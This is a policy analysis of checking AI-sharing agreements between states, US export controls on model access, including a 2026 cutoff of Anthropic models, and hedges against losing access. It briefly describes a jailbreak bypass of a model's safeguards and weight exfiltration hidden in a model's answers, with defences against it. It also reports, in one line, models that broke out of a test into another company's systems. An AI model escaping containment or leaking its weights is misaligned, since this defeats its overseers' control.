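Technical tests cannot detect many of the breaches that matter most to a provider, but people who work in the building can easily see them. For example, a clerk at the health ministry may know that interior ministry officers come in every Thursday with a list of names. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. They suggest holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

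Baker and colleagues come to a similar view. Three of the six kinds of verification they examine depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and could start with little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors such as power meters. States determined to cheat could probably get around all three of these until much more research is done. Nobody knows how well the human methods would work, however, and running a copy of a model takes few people, which makes it easier to keep secret.

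Inspectors could visit on a regular schedule or at short notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, models its surprise visits on the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let one member demand an inspection of a site in another. Inspectors at the health ministry could compute the hash of the weights on each machine, count the chips, check the seals and compare the access records with the staff list. They would find a retrained model still on the machines, but a ministry with an hour's warning could put the original file back before they arrived.

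Checks on the developer would use the same methods. Inspectors from the recipient state could interview the developer's engineers about which model foreign customers get and who can read their requests. Developers have accepted examiners from their own and friendly governments, but they may be unwilling to admit a foreign government's inspectors in return for one health ministry's business. A third state or an international body may be more acceptable to both sides, and could also report to neighbouring states outside the agreement. But it would need access to both sides' secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself leak sensitive information and concentrate power.

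### Arms exports and nuclear safeguards

Governments already check what happens to dangerous things they sell. The US Defense Department requires serial-number inventories of sensitive equipment such as night-vision devices and shoulder-fired missiles. Even this simple check is hard to carry out. In January 2024 the department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of such equipment sent to Ukraine. This meant that the department could not confirm from its records where that equipment was, not that anyone had diverted it.

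When an inventory does take place, it shows that the missiles counted in the storeroom in Kyiv are not on the black market. Model weights can be copied, so an inspector who finds them on the health ministry's server still doesn't know whether the army has them too.

Nuclear safeguards depend on counting material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a plant's records of what it has received and shipped with measurements of what is there, and use seals and cameras between visits. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing. If the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon, they try to detect the loss within about a month, because turning it into a bomb takes time. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to measure, and the thief can start using the copy the same day.

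The comparison works better for chips, which inspectors can count and which can't be copied like files. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By tracking chips, the provider state could therefore learn a good deal about how many people a recipient could serve with an unauthorised copy, or whether it could train its own model. Tracking would be much less useful for finding the sixteen chips that a small secret team needs.

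For the same reason, nobody can verify that a recipient has no second copy. Technical checks can restrict some ways of stealing the weights, such as hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that recomputing the answers can slow this kind of leak at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model takes more than 200 days instead of about one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add that such checks can limit the leak but cannot stop it, because a server has to send out answers. Neither method addresses someone copying the weights to a disk and carrying it away.

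Deletion is just as hard to prove. A supplier can weigh returned uranium, but it cannot check that a recipient has kept no copies of a model. At the end of an agreement, a ministry can wipe its servers in front of inspectors and let them take the disks away, but this accounts only for the disks they can see. A holder can prove that it has a file by answering questions about it, but has no similar way to prove that it doesn't. A provider that needs to be sure of getting a model back should keep it behind an API, or accept the remaining risk of a locked copy. If it transfers the weights, a promise to delete them is useful for legal reasons, but the provider should plan as if the recipient will keep them.

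The table shows how far each promise can be checked. The entries for in-country hosting apply if the lock holds and the machine is connected to the developer. Without that connection, the provider would have to rely mostly on inspections.

| Promise | API access | In-country hosting | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By the recipient** | | | |
| Keeps to the permitted uses | Partly: logs show requests but not always their purpose | Partly: depends on who sees the logs | Not by technical means; staff may report a breach |
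| Does not retrain the model | Checkable: the developer holds the weights | Partly: attestation and power meters | Partly: only on declared machines |
| Does not pass it on | Partly: resale of access can look like normal use | Partly: inspections and checks on outgoing data | Not checkable; a fingerprint helps if a copy surfaces |
| Keeps no copy at the end | Checkable: the recipient never had the weights | Partly: the developer withholds the key | Not checkable |
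| **By the provider** | | | |
| Supplies the promised model | Partly: somebody trusted must hold the weights | Partly: attestation, with a trusted reference version | Checkable: compare the file with the tested version |
| Does not quietly weaken it | Partly: recomputation, or repeated questions | Checkable if the recipient approves each update | Checkable: the file stays the same |
| Does not secretly log requests | Not checkable from outside | Partly: inspect the software and limit traffic | Checkable on an isolated network |
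| Has planted no hidden trigger | Not checkable | Not checkable | Not checkable, though the weights allow better tests |

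## When can a government license or cut off foreign access?

A recipient state that keeps all its promises can still lose access to a model if the provider state forbids the developer to supply it. In the United States, this power comes mainly from export control law. That law was written with goods, blueprints and software in mind, so it covers a file of weights sent abroad much more clearly than a service that people use from abroad.

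### Sending a file and answering a request

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Some technologies are on a control list and need a licence for many destinations. Others need one only if the country, the buyer or the intended use raises particular concern.

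If an American developer sends a model's weights to the health ministry in Warsaw, that is plainly an export. Letting a Polish engineer open the weights at the developer's San Francisco office may be a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

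If the ministry sends patient notes to an API and gets diagnoses back, the weights never leave the developer's machines. BIS traditionally regarded this as a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 which held that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Many in Congress seem to have read the law the same way, because in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing controls did not cover remote use.

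In-country hosting is harder to classify. The export regulations generally do not count sending properly encrypted technology as an export, provided the sender does not store it in Russia, China or certain other countries. But handing over the key can require the same licence as the technology itself. If a developer releases the key only to a sealed chip in Warsaw, nobody at the ministry can read the weights, and the rule was probably not written for this case.

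Export controls mostly do not apply to open-weight releases, because they do not cover technology and software already published for anyone to use. A developer might therefore need a licence to send the weights to one ministry but not to publish them worldwide.

### The framework of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in its last days, putting model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). A leading chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10,000 of them would have needed nearly four months at full speed to reach the threshold. The rule left out open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open ones.

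The framework divided the world into three tiers. The first was the United States and eighteen allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These countries could buy advanced chips with few limits, and companies based there could hold the controlled weights. Most other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on chips, and their organisations would normally have been refused the weights. The third tier, which included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could get neither. The ministry in Warsaw could still have used an API, but it would have found the weights far harder to obtain than a ministry in Berlin would.

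Nvidia, which stood to lose chip sales, called the rule misguided. The European Commission objected that it split the EU's single market by favouring some member states over others. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the second tier would turn to China for AI.

The threshold also had a technical weakness, because the amount of computing is a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights at each step. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token:

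6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 3% of the threshold, yet the model competed with the leading American models of its time. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The department did not enforce the rule in the meantime. This gave developers more freedom to share weights with friendly states, but it also left officials with no general rule to apply when they became worried about a particular model a year later.

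### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

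Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after Amodei refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

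The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign national, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

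Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, because billing addresses and internet connections do not reveal it. The order covered a French student in Chicago, for example, but not an American classmate. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

Talks with Anthropic's technical staff began at once. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but most foreign Mythos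 partners had to wait longer.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

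### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS privately inform a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS has often used these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, as Just Security notes, but this one covered every foreign national.

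The government did not publish a full legal argument, but lawyers have suggested it could argue that giving access releases the technology because users can distil the model. The essay in the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on this. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation also takes thousands of answers, so it is a poor reason to count each request as a release.

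A better argument for the government is that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may include certain tools for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote working attack code for someone in Warsaw, sending that code might be an export, but this argument would not cover a summary of a patient's record. Rozenshtein reasons that the government would have to justify a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The letter did not make this case. It restricted the models as a whole without identifying the controlled items that their answers might help someone develop.

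There were also doubts about the procedure. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before identifying an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had conducted a review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval.

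Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the statute. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed much of the pressure for a court to decide the question.

The critics seem to have the stronger case on API access, given BIS's own opinions and the bill that the House passed to extend the agency's powers. Few lawyers, however, would doubt that sending weights abroad is an export. The legal doubts about API access did not protect users in June. Anthropic obeyed within hours because it could have been prosecuted for refusing, and foreign users lost the models long before a court could have ruled.

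### The security case for and against

Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5 from doing the same. If those safeguards failed, a foreign intelligence service could have used Fable to attack American networks. A letter took effect the same day, whereas an ordinary rule would have taken months to write. The news site Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their discussions about the bypass.

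Anthropic's later tests weaken the argument. Several less capable models found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Withdrawing Fable would have done little to keep those abilities from an attacker. But the tests covered only what the reported technique had produced, so they do not rule out that someone might later have found a more serious bypass. Anthropic itself expected people to find such bypasses eventually.

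Nearly 150 security specialists had signed an open letter against the order by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they called it "unilateral disarmament" of Western cyber defenders. They pointed out that other models had similar abilities and that the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She argued that the requests in it were defensive, so a model that refused them would become worse at repairing software.

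This argument is strongest for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders, so the order took the model from the people it was meant to help. Defenders abroad fared worse, because American organisations were the first to get it back. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Still, the cutoff lasted less than three weeks, other models remained available, and none of the critics pointed to an attack that succeeded because of the cutoff.

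Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that, in the longer term, customers may choose Chinese models if they think Washington could cut off American ones without notice. They cited the share price of a Chinese developer, which roughly doubled after the June order. The rise shows what investors expected, though other news may have contributed. The senators also feared that American developers would respond to unpredictable pressure by making their models refuse too much. Anthropic's new filter, which blocks more ordinary programming work, is a small example.

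The order looks hard to justify on the public evidence about Fable, and harder still for Mythos. The government may have had better, unpublished evidence. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon, but he did not present that evaluation. A narrower order to repair or withdraw Fable would have addressed the reported bypass without taking Mythos from defenders, though it is unclear whether export law would have allowed it.

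### A request to OpenAI

During the Anthropic dispute, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. This first release was limited to the United States, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

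OpenAI complied but objected to making this routine. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Government experts continued testing the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

Officials and journalists described this outcome differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. But a week later Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process. Companies had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models,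 so they would have had good reason to treat a request as an order.

For foreign users, a government request can have much the same effect as a licence requirement. A ministry in Warsaw that is waiting for GPT-5.6 gets it later in either case. But the developer could challenge a formal requirement in court, and could not challenge a request because there would be no decision for a judge to review.

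### US rules in December 2026

The June executive order provides for a framework in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details.

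Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to foreign testing institutes, because a state negotiating for early access to a model cannot be sure that the developer is free to agree. For instance, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before the model's release, outsiders could not tell whether American rules had played a part.

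The five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, let companies appeal, and avoid cutting off allied users who pose no threat. They want Congress to write the process into law. Two House members proposed a more drastic power in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Their bill is the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported on 4 December that none of the main bills on frontier models had become law.

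The newest rule, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips used in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The rule avoids the legal problem of the June letter because it applies to a physical item that has to cross a border. BIS can therefore limit a remote service by controlling the chips, without having to show that the service is itself an export.

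The chip rule could affect recipient states that have nothing to do with Chinese AI policy. If a government in South-East Asia plans to host an American model in a data centre that also rents a large share of its capacity to a Chinese developer, it may now have trouble getting the chips. It would then have to choose between keeping the developer as a customer and getting the hardware for its own public services.

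Open weights remain the hardest case for export control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. Requiring approval before release could stop a dangerous American model, but the requirement would probably face a free-speech challenge, since the exemption for published software exists partly to protect the free exchange of information. It also would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. After publication, a government cannot restrict the file, but it can still try to restrict the chips or the companies that run the model for others.

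The table shows roughly how American rules apply to each form of sharing with a friendly state.

| Form of access | Is it an export? | What the US government can do |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Not under BIS's earlier opinions; the June 2026 letter assumed that it was | Send the developer a letter, or ask it to delay or limit a release |
| In-country hosting | Unclear: sending encrypted weights may not be, but releasing the key may | Restrict the key or the chips |
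| Weight transfer | Yes, but usually without a licence since the government abandoned the 2025 framework | Require a licence by letter, or return weights to the control list |
| Open-weight release | Generally not, once the weights are public | Persuade the developer before publication, or restrict chips afterwards |

### What China controls

China's leading developers mostly publish their weights, so its government has had less occasion to cut anyone off, but it has the legal means to do so. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and data as well as goods, and allows the government to restrict exports on national security grounds. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, officials added personalised recommendation algorithms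 and some interactive AI technologies to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. The entries described particular software functions rather than the weights of general models, and it is unclear how far they would apply to a model such as Kimi K3.

China has stricter rules for releasing models at home. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service to the public could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The measures do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China. They shape Chinese models' output on politics, which foreign users may notice, but they don't limit who abroad can download the weights.

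Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the American and Chinese governments have both shown the power and the will to decide which countries may use their models. The evidence is much clearer for the United States, which has withdrawn a model from the world. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures over American accusations of distillation, and it could respond without a new law by telling a handful of companies to keep their next models closed. This would damage China's reputation as a generous supplier to developing countries, and it would not affect the models people have already downloaded. A hospital running Kimi K3 on its own chips could keep using it, but might never receive the next version.

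## Can a recipient rely on access that another state can withdraw?

A provider state that would never share the weights of a strong model may still let foreigners use it through an API, because the developer can end the service. But that power also gives a recipient good reason not to build anything important on the model. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if the provider could promise to withdraw access only in response to real misuse, but the promise is hard to believe because the provider keeps the power to withdraw access and may later be tempted to break its word.

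Losing access does more harm the longer a state has relied on it. Suppose a health ministry moves its hospitals onto an American model. In the first month, losing the model would be a nuisance. Three years later the staff have forgotten the old routines, so a threat to cut the ministry off carries far more weight than it did when the two sides signed. The president who promised access may have left office by then. The developer can't guarantee access either, because its government can override any promise it makes. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that existing continuity plans had not allowed for a working supplier being legally barred from serving its customer.

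### Cutting others off, and watching them

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can use its place in a network against others. Many networks run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can deny others the use of it (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, under EU rules and strong American pressure.

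Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. The US directive of June 2026 is an example of the chokepoint effect, in which a state cuts off access to the hub. The panopticon effect, in which a state monitors how others use the hub, comes from the developer's logs, which the provider state may be able to obtain through the courts. A recipient can avoid one effect and still be exposed to the other. For example, if it runs a locked model with an expiring key, the provider can end its access but can't monitor its use.

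The comparison with SWIFT somewhat overstates the provider's power. A bank has to use SWIFT because the banks it deals with use it, so a rival network starts out nearly useless. A hospital gets the same help from a model whether or not anyone else uses it, so it can switch as soon as it finds a good enough substitute.

### How governments and companies reacted

After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Canada had received access to Mythos only that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reported that Canadians saw the order as a sign that middle powers needed to guarantee their access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call", though Cohere benefits if customers look for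 alternatives to American models.

Allies were more restrained in formal settings. Before the NATO summit in July, an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus. US senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that Washington would not "alienate them" over access to models.

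Companies may have moved faster. The think tank CEPA said European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. In another commentary, it noted that startups in the United States and Europe were shifting to Chinese models. Price could explain much of that shift, since Kimi K3 cost about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Clear changes in government purchasing are harder to find. Much of the spending on national AI began before the shutdown, including the £500 million investment programme that Britain's Sovereign AI Unit launched in April 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, kept seeking access to Mythos and was testing it by September. Governments seem to have hedged against losing access to American suppliers while continuing to use them.

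The US government takes similar precautions. A presidential memorandum signed a week before the June order directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### Is GPS a good precedent?

The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone drove even allies to duplicate the system. The builders had other motives, such as supporting their space industries, so fear of denial explains only part of the spending.

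If AI models follow this pattern, reassurance from Washington will not stop friendly states from paying for alternatives, but they will probably keep using American models too. Galileo and BeiDou did not replace GPS, and an ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems.

In one respect, states have more reason to seek alternatives to foreign models than to GPS, because an API user sends its documents abroad. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so its owner reveals nothing to the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski also think assurances are less credible for AI because private firms own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But private ownership could also make assurances more credible, since developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and so have a strong reason to lobby against a cutoff.

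The comparison with satellite navigation is least reliable on timing. The EU committed to Galileo in 2002, and the first services began in 2016. The delay was tolerable because satellite navigation did much the same job in 2016 as in 2002. If a state spent 14 years matching the best AI model of 2026, its model would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

Two estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite show the difficulty. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, while the cost of leading training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Take a model whose final training run costs $100 million today:

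The same ability in two years: $100 million ÷ 2³ ≈ $12 million

A leading model in two years: $100 million × 3.5² ≈ $1.2 billion

Growth may slow as power and capital run short, so the second figure could be too high. Still, a state that builds the equivalent of today's model in two years, quite cheaply, can be no closer to the frontier. It can also download a recent model that someone else paid to train, an option Europe lacked with GPS. Fear of losing access will therefore probably lead most states to arrange fallbacks, and only a few to attempt their own alternative, as Europe did with Galileo.

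### Promises and notice periods

The cheapest remedy is a contract with the developer, which can require notice before a withdrawal, help with moving to another supplier, and a refund. The contract cannot override an order from the provider state, so it mostly protects the recipient against the developer's own commercial decisions.

An agreement between governments is made with the party that can withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the kind of assurances that states seek for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Such an agreement costs little money, but the providing state will want something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China.

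Such an agreement has two weaknesses. Trade treaties usually let a state set aside its obligations for national security, and often let that state decide when the exception applies. American law also provides little basis for a binding promise of access. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials have had to improvise with export controls. One president's assurance could lapse under the next, but Congress could write conditions into law that a court would enforce.

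Recipients can make the promise of continued access more believable if they have something to withhold in return. The Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, the dominant manufacturer of the chips. The US government would think carefully before cutting off either country. Kenya has no comparable leverage and would do better to negotiate as part of a group.

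A notice period prevents an interruption only if it is longer than the time needed to switch to another model. If the health ministry needs four months to test a replacement on patient records, 30 days' notice lets it shut the service down in an orderly way but not keep it running. Practising the switch regularly shortens the time needed, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend testing the switch to a fallback for security-critical work.

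### A copy in neutral hands

Software companies have long used escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. States could do the same with model weights. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy with a custodian in, say, Switzerland, who would release it to the health ministry if the provider cut off access for a reason the agreement did not allow.

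No government appears to have arranged for a custodian to hold a leading model's weights in case access is withdrawn, and there are serious obstacles. Depositing the weights abroad is an export, so the provider state could block it. The custodian's site also gives thieves another place to steal them from. The deposit must be updated with every new version, or the recipient ministry will eventually receive a model that its software no longer works with. The ministry must also have chips and staff ready to run the model.

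The hardest part is deciding when to release the copy. If the provider withdrew a model because criminals had learned to misuse it, releasing the weights would make the misuse worse. The custodian would have to judge whether the safety claim was true, often on secret evidence, while the provider state pressed it to do nothing. The decision would be easier for an older model whose dangers were understood and whose abilities were already widely available.

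### More suppliers and shared machines

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. Two American suppliers would have given only partial protection in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's strongest models and asked OpenAI to limit its next model. But a Chinese supplier brings its own risks of surveillance and cutoff. The ministry also has to test every model, and its staff have to learn how each one fails.

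Neighbouring states can share computing capacity that none could afford alone. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and help build four or five large sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. Europe still imports the chips and pays roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. Members also have to agree whose hospitals get priority when an outage leaves too little capacity for everyone.

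National projects often have the same dependence on foreign technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks them in its Sovereign AI Index. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the disclosed investment. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

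Working with an American partner does not always give the United States the power to shut a system down, though. Once a ministry owns its chips and holds usable weights, an export order can block replacements and updates but cannot stop the existing machines. The ministry would have years to respond instead of hours.

### What does independence cost?

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of four options for a state that does not train a leading model. The table adds a fifth option, training one at home, and gives the main weakness of each.

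| What the state acquires | Indicative cost | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign model | Imported chips, and models that age |
| Legal control over data, with power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data | Does not keep any model running |
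| Models fine-tuned for national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers | Needs new weights from abroad |
| Testing bodies and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying models it cannot judge or use | Staff leave for better-paid jobs |
| A leading model trained at home | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips alone | Losing foreign models altogether, if it succeeds | Costs that multiply each year, and imported chips |

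These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but the difference between the last row and the others is too large to be explained by errors in the estimates. Britain is an example of how far a rich state can get. Its public computing capacity for AI grew about tenfold in a year, but its main machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, whereas a leading training cluster needs 130 to 180. Britain is buying what the first four rows of the table describe, and does not claim in its official documents that it will match the leaders.

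Many states would struggle even with the first row. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of these offer the chips used for AI. For many other countries, the realistic choice is smaller open-weight models, which run on ordinary servers. These may be good enough to sort patient notes but less useful for defending against a skilled attacker.

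### Open weights as insurance

A stored copy of an open-weight model protects against a sudden cutoff, the event recipients fear most, because nobody abroad can switch it off. The ministry can also choose and test the model in advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cutoff would cost the health ministry $30 million in disruption, and that keeping a stored model as a fallback costs $3 million a year but would reduce the damage to $6 million. The fallback saves $24 million per cutoff, so on average it pays for itself if the chance of a cutoff exceeds 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5% a year. A ministry that cares about patients' safety as well as money should buy it even if the chance is somewhat lower. The fallback would also help during ordinary outages.

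The value of an open-weight model as a fallback depends on how good the model is. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by Epoch AI that leading open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. A hospital would hardly notice a three-month difference, but a team defending a power grid might if attackers have the newer model.

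The insurance has other drawbacks, and one is that safeguards can be poor. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in a US government test, according to an August commentary from CNAS (2026). This matters less for a guarded ministry system than for a public chatbot, but the ministry would have to add its own filters. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away to sell the costly products around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks. A ministry that runs a free model on a Chinese company's cloud depends on a new supplier that can cut it off.

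One objection is that the worry about dependence is exaggerated, because capable models spread whatever governments do. American controls on encryption software in the 1990s failed for a similar reason. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls fail slowly, and a state locked out for months during rapid progress can suffer real harm. Stored weights would limit that harm, but only if the state already has the machines to run them.

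### Could Washington or Beijing restrict open weights?

The insurance also relies heavily on one country. The leading open-weight models named in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) are all Chinese. Since the summer of 2026, both governments have considered limits on such models.

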